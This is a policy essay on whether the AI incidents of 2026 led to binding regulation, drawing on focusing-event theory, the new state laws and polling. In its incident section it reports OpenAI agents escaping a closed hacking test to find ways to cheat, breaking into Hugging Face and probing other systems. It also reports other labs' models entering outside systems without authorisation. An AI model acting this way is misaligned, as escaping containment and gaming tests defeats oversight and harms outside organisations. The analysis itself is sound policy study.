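# Regulation imposed on AI companies after a major shock

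## What it means to impose rules on an AI company

Governments have long regulated hazardous industries such as aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and many of the rules in those industries date from the months after an accident. Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) is newer and less extensive. It mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also build such models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Until recently, these companies mostly decided for themselves how to test a model and when to release it. In the summer of 2026, several of them disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests, and the companies then faced a real possibility of having rules imposed on them.

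An imposed regime is a set of binding, enforceable rules that an outside authority places on a party whether or not it consents. This definition is hard to apply to AI companies because many of the arrangements American officials and developers have made since 2023 fall between a promise and a law.

Several public bodies can impose rules on an AI developer in the United States. Congress or a state legislature can pass a statute that covers every company of a certain kind. An agency can use powers it already has by statute, which can be much quicker. On June 12, 2026, for example, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A state attorney general can sue a company for breaking the state's rules.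 A court decides the suit, and its order binds only that company.

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal officials, and it reaches a private company only where the law already gives one of those officials power over that company. Congress has not yet passed a statute on frontier models. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, describes bills that stalled in committee over partisanship, competition with China, and whether federal law should override state law. The European Union has such a statute, the AI Act, and the European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

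### Spontaneous, negotiated and imposed regimes

In international relations, a "regime" is the set of norms, rules and procedures that govern one area of activity, such as trade or fishing. Young (1982), in *Regime dynamics*, identified three ways regimes arise among states and called the results spontaneous, negotiated and imposed orders. Levy, Young and Zürn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, later explained the differences. A spontaneous regime emerges when the parties' expectations converge without conscious effort. A negotiated regime results from deliberate bargaining over an explicit agreement. An imposed regime is one that a powerful actor, or a small coalition of them, prefers and gets the others to accept.

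The AI industry has examples of rules that arose through custom, bargaining and imposition. Developers commonly publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks when they release it, a practice that spread between companies before any law required it. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached negotiated agreements to let the government test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. A state statute with penalties is the clearest example of imposition.

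Levy and his co-authors caution that the three types are analytic, and they expect most real regimes to contain some of each. A negotiation between unequal parties, for instance, usually involves some imposition.

*The Demand for International Regimes* (Keohane 1982) defines an imposed regime as an agreement that the parties reach "within constraints that are mandated by powerful actors". Keohane needed to include these constraints because he modelled states as buyers in a market, who can always decline what is on offer. If every regime is in some sense voluntary, power has to lie in how bad the alternatives are, and a weak state may sign freely without having had a good option.

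Unlike states, companies have a government above them, so a legislature can order a developer to follow a rule without having to induce it to accept. The clear cases of imposition are therefore clearer for companies than they ever are for states. Keohane's version remains useful for less clear cases, where a company agrees to something while an official with real power watches.

### Three questions to ask of a rule

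Adapting Young's scheme to companies means asking who wrote the rule, whether the company could refuse it, and what happens if the company disobeys.

A rule is self-regulation, rather than imposed regulation, if the company wrote it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Instead of releasing the model broadly, the company chose to give access to selected operators of critical infrastructure and committed $100 million to help them repair their systems. As Just Security stresses, no regulator had the authority to demand these steps, and no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model broadly. Because the rule was Anthropic's own, the company could have dropped it the following week without penalty.

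Voluntary commitments differ from self-regulation in that someone outside the company helps write them. The company can still decline to sign, and in most cases it can withdraw later. Its freedom to refuse is often a matter of degree, because it may lose government contracts or goodwill even when refusing is legal.

The consequences of breaking a rule also matter, because one that comes from a legislature and applies to everyone may still do nothing if no one can fine, sue or stop a company that ignores it.

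A law still binds a company that lobbied for it. The company may have wanted the law because it already does what the law requires, so that the new cost falls on its rivals, or because it prefers one rule to fifty. Once the statute is in force, the company has to obey it on the same terms as a company that fought it, even if it later changes its mind. Such laws cause the most confusion because critics tend to describe them as the industry's own. Authorship is the weakest of the three tests, because it is better evidence of how demanding a rule will be than of whether the rule binds.

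### The June 2026 order on pre-release vetting

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026, about two months after the Mythos announcement. The order gave a group of agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. In the classified process, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as a "covered frontier model". Under the voluntary framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model met that description, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model went to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

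By early August the framework existed, and the companies that had attended a White House meeting on it had agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry, like the public, did not know which models the framework covered, where the thresholds lay or who the trusted partners were, and that smaller labs were unhappy about this. The large developers negotiated the framework, so a small developer that later comes under it will be subject to terms that others have already settled.

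As written, the framework fails two of the three tests, because a developer may refuse and the order sets no penalty for refusing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, nevertheless says it amounts to licensing. Its argument rests mostly on events in June, while officials were still drafting. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put its export controls on Mythos and Fable. Two weeks after that, OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said that the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release in July. The think tank argues that after these events, no developer could treat the government's next request as optional.

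The sequence is suggestive but does not settle the main point. The export controls cannot have punished Anthropic for staying out of the framework, because the framework was not finished until August. OpenAI's statements show that it would have preferred a different launch, but not what it expected to happen if it went ahead with that launch anyway. The think tank itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

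The export controls and the framework seem best labeled separately. The controls were binding on Anthropic, though an order against two models from one company falls far short of a set of rules. The framework is voluntary by its terms, but it is backed by a threat whose size outsiders cannot measure. Keohane would probably count the framework as imposed. Under the narrower definition it is not, but it would be if the Commerce Department used export controls against a developer that had declined to take part.

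### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the accord's wording on hacking to disclosures that summer, when Anthropic reported four cases of its models entering outside systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI reported incidents of their own.

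The text runs to two pages, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of it. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
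- An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they uncover.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

The accord is not law. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, also describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and, at least until the companies agree on standards, decide much of how it is tested. A company that skipped the audit would face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord, though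 it might face a claim under consumer protection law if it had told customers it was audited.

The accord is therefore a negotiated arrangement with a public audience, but it could still change behaviour. Levy and colleagues use the term "dead letter regimes" for explicit rules around which the parties' expectations never converge. They suggest some signs that a regime is not a dead letter: clear violations remain rare, those harmed by a violation appeal to the rules in protest, and the violator does not deny that the rules exist. Two months is too soon to look for these signs. Illinois has also written independent audits into a statute, so in a few years it should be possible to compare companies' conduct under the promise and under the law.

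### Promises made under threat of legislation

The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Legislation had seemed much closer in 2023. That July the Biden White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven leading AI companies. It also said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Four of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) then founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to work on safety research and best practices.

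Political scientists describe bargains like this as taking place in the shadow of hierarchy: the government does not command, but everyone knows that it could. It is difficult to establish whether this implicit threat led to the companies' promises in 2023. The timing is consistent with that, but the companies may instead have wanted publicity or a say in the order that was coming, or they may have promised what they were doing anyway. Better evidence would be a company's internal papers, or a commitment that copied a pending bill and lapsed once the bill had died.

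A promise of this kind does not count as an imposed regime, even if the threat behind it was real, because the pressure comes from the government of the day and can disappear with it. Biden's order did follow in October 2023, and it required developers to report their largest training runs and share their safety measures, but Trump rescinded it. The threat behind the 2026 accord was even weaker, since the president who signed it was arguing against new safety rules at the time.

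### SB 53 and the other binding laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, fully meets the definition. It requires a large developer to write, implement and publish a safety framework, which sets out its technical and organisational protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation, including failure to follow its own framework. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025 and technology trade groups lobbied against it, but a company's current obligations do not depend on whether it supported the bill.

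Under SB 53, the legislature requires each developer to have a framework, but the developer writes it. A company that promises little therefore has little to comply with, and it may revise its promises if it publishes the change and gives reasons. The law thus makes self-regulation enforceable without setting a standard for how safe a model must be. The fight over SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, helps explain this restraint. That bill would have required safety evaluations and a way to shut a model down, and would have let the attorney general sue for damages over catastrophic harm.

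Before the summer's incidents, New York, Illinois and the European Union had also adopted binding laws on frontier developers. As of early December 2026, California's SB 53 has been in effect since January, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* explains that New York's governor signed the original bill on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to align with California's. *New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) judged the remaining differences minor but meaningful. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties start in 2028, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws around transparency, safety frameworks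 and incident reporting. All three cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the elementary steps of computer arithmetic, whereas the EU's threshold is 10²⁵, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers above that threshold to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Those duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission can enforce them from August 2026.

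Companies influenced these statutes to differing degrees. New York's legislature first passed a requirement for outside audits, but it was dropped after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Illinois kept its audit requirement despite fierce lobbying by the technology industry, in which Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part, but the auditor checks a company against the company's own standards. The statutes also shaped a voluntary "Frontier Governance Framework", which Crowell & Moring say was designed expressly to match the three states' requirements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, despite the federal government's active opposition to state regulation.

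Under that consensus, developers mainly have to disclose information. SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophe, 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, and requires a company to report how it guards against one. Just Security observes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets a regulator halt a release or require a particular safeguard. The EU's rules leave developers wide discretion over how much mitigation is enough.

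## What counts as a major shock

The existing state and European laws on frontier models predate the incidents of summer 2026, so legislatures can regulate AI without waiting for an accident. Accidents can still move an issue up the agenda far faster than ordinary lobbying, and political scientists have been trying since the 1980s to work out which accidents do.

### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book. He argued that a problem usually needs a push to get a government's attention, which might come from a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience. Thomas Birkland, who studies disaster policy, narrowed the term in 1997 and still considers Kingdon's version too broad (Birkland 2018).

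Under Birkland's definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It harms a particular area or community of interest, or reveals that such harm could follow. The public and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time. This gives critics as good a chance as officials to say what went wrong, whereas officials who hear of a problem early can settle on an explanation before anyone asks for one.

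In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and concluded that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field. Birkland uses the term "potential focusing event" because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will draw.

Researchers disagree about whether COVID-19 fits the definition of a focusing event. In *During Disaster* (2021), DeLeo, Taylor, Birkland and colleagues counted mentions of infectious diseases in the New York Times and the Congressional Record from 1995 to 2020, and found that COVID-19 had a profound effect on both. Yet they do not consider it a classic focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic, the disease spread over months and no single region bore the harm. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls it a prime example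 of a focusing event.

The disagreement is partly about terminology, since both sides accept that the pandemic dominated the agenda. DeLeo and colleagues also see no clear boundary between a focusing event and a rapid build-up of indicators, the statistics that track a problem. Swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 spread quickly enough to affect governments much as a sudden disaster would.

Birkland defines a focusing event by how it happens and how people learn of it, whereas a warning shot has to make a larger future danger credible. An explosion at a chemical plant could focus attention on plant safety without persuading anyone that something worse is coming. An event can be both, because Birkland includes events that only reveal a possible harm.

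In a near miss, serious harm almost happens. Engineers can learn from one that nobody outside the company hears about, but it cannot affect public debate until someone discloses it. A harm that builds up slowly, such as a gradual loss of entry-level jobs, might do more damage in total than any single accident, but there would be no day on which everyone learned of it.

Writers on AI risk disagree about what an event must do to count as a warning shot. One proposed test is whether it changes the minds of half of current sceptics. A contributor to *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* objects that COVID-19 would probably fail this test as a warning about pandemics. The contributor prefers a less demanding test and expects many AI failures to meet it, such as AI systems embezzling money or threatening their users. Another proposal requires a sudden event at least a tenth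 as deadly as the September 11 attacks, or roughly 300 deaths. No event in the summer of 2026 came close to that threshold.

### How harm can be concentrated

Harm can be concentrated in time, in place, on identifiable victims or on one culprit. Industrial accidents often combine these properties, but one can occur without the others, and each affects attention and blame differently.

Sudden harm gets attention because newsrooms and legislators are all dealing with it at the same time, but it does not necessarily increase blame. DeLeo and colleagues explain that the people responsible for a sudden disaster can present it as unforeseeable, so that it looks like bad luck instead of negligence. Evidence of earlier warning signs weakens that defence, so what investigators learn afterwards can affect blame as much as the event itself.

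When an issue is concentrated in one place, local reporters can cover it and elected representatives have to answer for it. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, for example, damaged a particular stretch of coastline. Harm done through software usually isn't tied to a place, though it may fall on a particular group, such as the users of one service. Data centres are an exception within AI because people live near them. This may be part of why opposition to data centres has become a local election issue, while the risks of the models they run remain more abstract.

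Identifiable victims can testify, give interviews and sue, and they keep pressing an issue after news coverage fades. If the same loss is spread over millions of people, hardly anyone has a reason to organise. Pressure for regulation is also stronger when voters can imagine themselves in the victim's place, which is easier with a hospital patient than with a technology company.

When a shock is clearly one company's fault, the response can be narrower. Competitors can say that the company was careless and that the rest of the industry needs no new rules. That argument is harder to make once several companies report similar failures. A shock with one obvious culprit may therefore be more likely to lead to a lawsuit or an order against that company, while a series of incidents at different companies makes a stronger case for a general law.

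People also dispute who or what is to blame for a shock. Birkland found that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after a focusing event. With AI, they can do so by arguing over whether to blame the technology or the people running it.

### Conditions for an effective warning shot

In 2026, a group of researchers who favour an immediate halt to frontier AI development proposed eight conditions for a warning shot to produce effective action:

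- Likely: the event is plausible, given what people now know.
- Timely: it comes while prevention is still possible.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
- Sudden: people experience it as a moment, and do not get used to it by degrees.
- Unexpected: it falls outside what its audience thought plausible, so that they re-examine their beliefs.
- Attributed to AI: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
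- Productive of backlash: it turns people against continued AI development, where another event might make them want more AI.
- Met by an available response: a well-formed policy already exists, with advocates in a position to promote it.

The researchers applied the first seven to several scenarios. They left out the eighth because it depends more on advocates' preparations than on the event.

A pandemic that someone started with the help of AI would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but it would be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists have not settled the origin of COVID-19, or even where the 1918 influenza began. Investigators would have to trace the pathogen and then show that AI had substantially helped to create it. The AI developer's records might help, but the company might not have kept them or might want to hide the misuse. A backlash against AI is also doubtful, because governments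 would probably use AI to fight the disease and might fund more AI development. A severe pandemic could also leave them little time to regulate AI while development continued.

Military uses of AI are poor candidates for a major shock. Armies have brought AI into command systems gradually and often in secret, and officers who find it useful have little reason to turn against it. Footage of an armed robot confronting a crowd would be shocking, but the public has already got used to several steps in that direction and might blame the police or the robot's manufacturer. A leap in the quality of drone software could alarm defence officials, but they would most likely respond by investing more.

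An AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure would fairly easily meet the requirement that a shock be visceral. In 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, to shut down its pipeline, and people queued for petrol across the south-east. A 2015 hack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians was more sophisticated but made little impression outside the security profession. The researchers infer that disruption to daily life matters more than technical sophistication. That is plausible, though Americans had other reasons to care more about an American pipeline. The researchers are less confident that an infrastructure attack would seem sudden or unexpected, since such attacks are now familiar. The public might also direct its anger at a foreign government, or accept the argument that defenders need better AI.

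Some people worried about AI conclude that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response, and that governments should act now. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to react, so any survivable disaster would almost certainly come from a weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. Others who share their concern are more hopeful that politicians could act without a disaster once they realise their own lives are at stake, as governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one. That precedent is not very reassuring, because several of those governments responded by trying to build the weapons.

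The eight conditions are a useful checklist, but they rest on judgement and a few examples, and their proponents have not tested them on a sample of past disasters. The backlash condition also reflects what the proponents want. Someone who wanted mandatory audits rather than a halt could count an event as successful even if the public remained keen on AI.

### The incidents and warnings of summer 2026

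In the summer's best-known incident, OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack and had relaxed their safeguards for the test. The test was meant to take place in a closed environment, but the agents found a way out. According to OpenAI, they were looking for information that would let them cheat on the test. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on July 21. The Korea Times reported that Hugging Face had announced an intrusion the week before and suspected an AI agent, but did not know whose it was.

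A month later, on August 26, OpenAI published a longer account in which it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, also reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had independently found that more than 700 agents took part in the attack.

The July disclosure fits Birkland's definition well. It was sudden for everyone outside the two companies, it had no close precedent, and lawmakers and the public learned of it from the same announcements. The immediate harm was to one company, and most of the concern was about what more capable agents might do.

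The intrusion meets the eight conditions less evenly. Attribution was unusually clear because the developer said its own models were responsible. The agents' autonomy surprised even some specialists. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters it was the highest he had seen in a language model's cyber operations. But the intrusion did little physical harm and interrupted nothing that most people use, so it was much less visceral than a fuel shortage. Not everyone who took it seriously wanted less AI, either. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said it had strengthened his belief that defenders need wide access to open-source models.

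People also disagreed about blame. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to talk of an AI acting on its own, since people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep made much the same point, adding that people had kept the test running after warning signs appeared. Their argument affects which rules would follow from the incident, though it would not make the incident less alarming. If the main fault was OpenAI's management of the test, the natural remedy is to require developers to contain and monitor their models. Someone who thinks the models themselves are the problem may want limits on building them.

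By September 9 Anthropic and Meta had made their own disclosures, so the problem no longer seemed limited to one company. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had compromised two Hugging Face accounts as early as May 13 and had apparently been probing Hugging Face's network for weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reported no evidence that this earlier attempt led to a breach. Nobody noticed what was close to a near miss in May, but by September it had become evidence that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals should have prompted a faster response.

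Outside researchers also linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a repository of software packages. In the RubyGems case, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of their AI's role only after an AI safety group, the Nightingale Collective, had found it. Identifying AI as the source therefore depended partly on volunteers and nonprofits who could recognise the agents' behaviour, and without them some of these incidents might have been mistaken for ordinary hacking.

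Then, in early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and said publicly that he was leaving the industry. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly and warned that AI could escape human control. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reported a broader political reaction than earlier warnings from AI company staff had drawn. Most of the lawmakers who called for new rules that week were Democrats, but several Republicans joined them, including Senator Ted Cruz, and some of the lawmakers rarely take a forceful part in debates about AI. California enacted a law on independent auditors of AI products the same week.

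Coxon's resignation does not fit Birkland's definition well, because it was not an accident and harmed nobody, though it would count as a symbol under Kingdon's. The intrusions probably made the warning about loss of control easier to believe, since a company had admitted losing control of its agents seven weeks earlier. Hubinger's endorsement may have added to the resignation's effect, because he still worked at the company he was criticising. The approach of the midterm elections on November 3 may have done so too. A single case cannot show how much each factor contributed.

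The sequence fits research that DeLeo and colleagues review, which suggests that one-off events seldom create an opportunity for new policy and that experience with a problem has to build up first. Summer 2026 looks more like such a build-up than a single shock, though the July disclosure was dramatic enough to mark its start.

### Public opinion before and after

Americans already wanted more regulation of AI before the July disclosure. In a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a Fox News poll in May, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). In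 June, 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies, and mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The institute campaigns on AI policy and chose the alternatives, so its result deserves more caution than the other two.

AI was not yet a priority for most voters. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters that ended on June 3, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

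Support for regulation was also very high after the incidents. In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% a bad one in the online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

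These later figures cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones, because few pollsters asked the same question before and after. A person can think in March that the government does too little and in September that companies should meet independent standards without having changed their mind. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) supplies one of the comparisons below, on data centres.

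| Question | Earlier result | September 2026 | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% (March) | 53% | −2 |
| Would oppose an AI data centre in their community (Claims Journal) | 65% (March) | 72% | +7 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (The Straits Times) | 36% (August) | 39% | +3 |

The two Quinnipiac samples have margins of error of 3.3 and 3.5 points, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation only for differences of nearly 5 points or more. Only the data-centre result changed by that much. The Reuters/Ipsos change would also be within sampling error if the August sample was about as large as September's. That comparison starts after the July disclosure, so it is more relevant to Coxon's warning and the publicity that followed than to the disclosure itself.

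The largest recorded shift came before the intrusions, when the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55% in Quinnipiac's polling between April 2025 and March 2026. Bentley University and Gallup, who ask a similar question each year, also found a rise, from 31% to nearly four in ten, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Their figures are much lower than Quinnipiac's, which shows how much results depend on the pollster and the wording.

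People may have come to care more about AI over the summer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a November NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That is far more than the 6% who named AI among their top two issues, but the two questions are very different. Naming AI as a top-two issue is a much stricter test than agreeing that it mattered, and the exit poll also asked about data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity prices.

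Public opinion outside the United States was similar in September. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reported a poll for Politico of more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the US), where between 45% and 51% favoured a pause in developing more powerful AI. In a British poll by Opinium, almost one in four respondents said the warnings had led them to stop using AI or use it less, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. But people often misjudge why their habits have changed, and a question that mentions the warnings suggests an explanation to them.

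None of these polls can isolate the effect of the incidents. Everyone was exposed to the same news, so there is no comparison group, and the incidents happened in the same months as an election campaign, arguments over data centres, and calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies. A survey experiment could create a comparison group by giving a random half of its respondents an account of the Hugging Face intrusion before asking everyone about regulation. But this would only measure the effect of reading one summary on people who had mostly heard the news already.

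A better before-and-after comparison is still possible. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19, finishing two days before OpenAI's disclosure, and repeated some questions it had asked in February and March. If it asks those questions again, researchers can compare any change over the summer with the trend already under way.

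## Why a shock does or does not lead to binding rules

Most Americans already wanted more regulation of AI before the intrusions of summer 2026, yet by early December Congress had still passed no law on frontier models. People who expect an accident to bring regulation usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. A shock draws public attention to a danger.
2. The attention puts the problem on the government's agenda, the short list of matters that officials are actively working on.
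3. Someone has a workable proposal ready.
4. The people able to block the proposal give way.
5. The resulting rule constrains developers.

The argument holds only if all five steps occur. If each had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had occurred, all five would occur only about a third of the time. Attention was plentiful in 2026, so the later steps deserve most of the scrutiny.

### Two theories of sudden policy change

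John Kingdon's multiple streams framework explains how problems reach the agenda through three processes that usually run independently. Problems compete for officials' attention. Specialists inside and outside government work on solutions, often for years, whether or not anyone has asked for them. Politics changes with elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. Occasionally all three line up for a short period, which Kingdon called a policy window. During a window, "policy entrepreneurs", who put their own time and money into a proposal, try to persuade officials that it solves the current problem.

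Kingdon built on a 1972 theory of organisations in which there are always "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer" (quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, 2026). If that is right, the rule that follows a shock will often be one that someone wrote earlier for a somewhat different purpose.

Kingdon's multiple streams framework explains how an issue gets onto the agenda better than it explains what is then decided, because Kingdon designed it for agendas and other researchers extended it to decisions. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* also acknowledges complaints that researchers use the framework loosely, citing a 2016 review of over 300 articles which found that authors used Kingdon's terms but did not always define them as he did. A policy window is also much easier to identify in hindsight than while it is open.

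Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones published their theory of "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology, in 1993. They argued that policy in a field can stay the same for decades because a small group of officials, companies and experts controls it, and a favourable public image of the field protects them. A shock can spoil that image. People who had ignored the subject then get involved, and the dispute moves to places the insiders do not control, such as a full legislature instead of one specialised committee.

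*Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner) attributes most of the stop-start pattern in policymaking to institutional friction, meaning the obstacles between what the public wants and what the government does. Where there are many obstacles, policy can stay the same for years under moderate pressure and then change a great deal at once. So a shock that produces no law might still have added to the pressure for one. That could well be true of AI in 2026, but the claim is hard to disprove because it is compatible with almost any amount of inaction.

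*Punctuations, Institutions, and the Diversity of Nuclear Power* calls the theory useful but incomplete, because countries often react very differently to the same shock. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, for example, Germany decided to close all its reactors, while neighbouring France kept generating most of its electricity from nuclear power. A country's history and culture affect how its government responds to an accident, and neither theory does much to explain their influence.

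### Why earthquakes changed more laws than hurricanes

Earthquakes and hurricanes both kill people and dominate the news, but American legislators have learned much more from earthquakes. *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (Birkland, 2005) matches 16 laws, programmes and studies, most of them Californian, to the earthquakes that preceded them.

| Earthquake | What followed |
| --- | --- |
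| Long Beach, 1933 | Field Act on school buildings; Riley Act |
| Alaska, 1964 | National Academy of Sciences studies |
| San Fernando, 1971 | Laws on hospitals, fault zones, recording instruments and a safety commission; a programme to strengthen bridges |
| Coalinga, 1983 | Law on unreinforced masonry |
| Mexico City, 1985 | Two California laws, on hazard reduction and on essential-services buildings |
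| Loma Prieta, 1989 | Bond measure for public buildings; hazard-mapping law |
| Northridge, 1994 | Programmes for hospitals and marine oil terminals |
| Several, including Alaska and China | National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act, 1977 |

Birkland found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had as much influence on state policy. The federal government has had an earthquake programme since 1977 but a wind-hazard programme only since 2004.

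Part of his explanation is physical. Forecasters can warn of a hurricane, so people evacuate and get used to the routine. Nobody can predict an earthquake, and the dread makes people more willing to prepare. Large earthquakes also kept striking the same state. Engineers can do most of the work of protecting buildings from earthquakes, but protection against hurricanes depends on limiting where people build, which is generally unpopular.

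The other part of the explanation is who paid attention between disasters. Seismologists and structural engineers formed a large profession that wanted a national programme, and no equivalent group existed for hurricanes. Birkland found that when witnesses before Congress were not discussing a particular earthquake, they mainly discussed the national programme for reducing earthquake hazards. Witnesses on hurricanes mainly discussed disaster relief, whether or not they were discussing a particular storm.

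That profession took decades to form. After the earthquakes in San Francisco in 1906 and Santa Barbara in 1925, local boosters denied that there was much danger. The earliest laws in the table date from 1933. Even the national act came 13 years after the Alaska earthquake, with help from President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, and Senator Alan Cranston.

The table cannot show how often earthquakes lead to laws, because it omits earthquakes after which nothing changed, and some of the laws might have passed anyway. Still, the contrast with hurricanes is large enough to suggest that damage and news coverage alone are not enough to produce laws.

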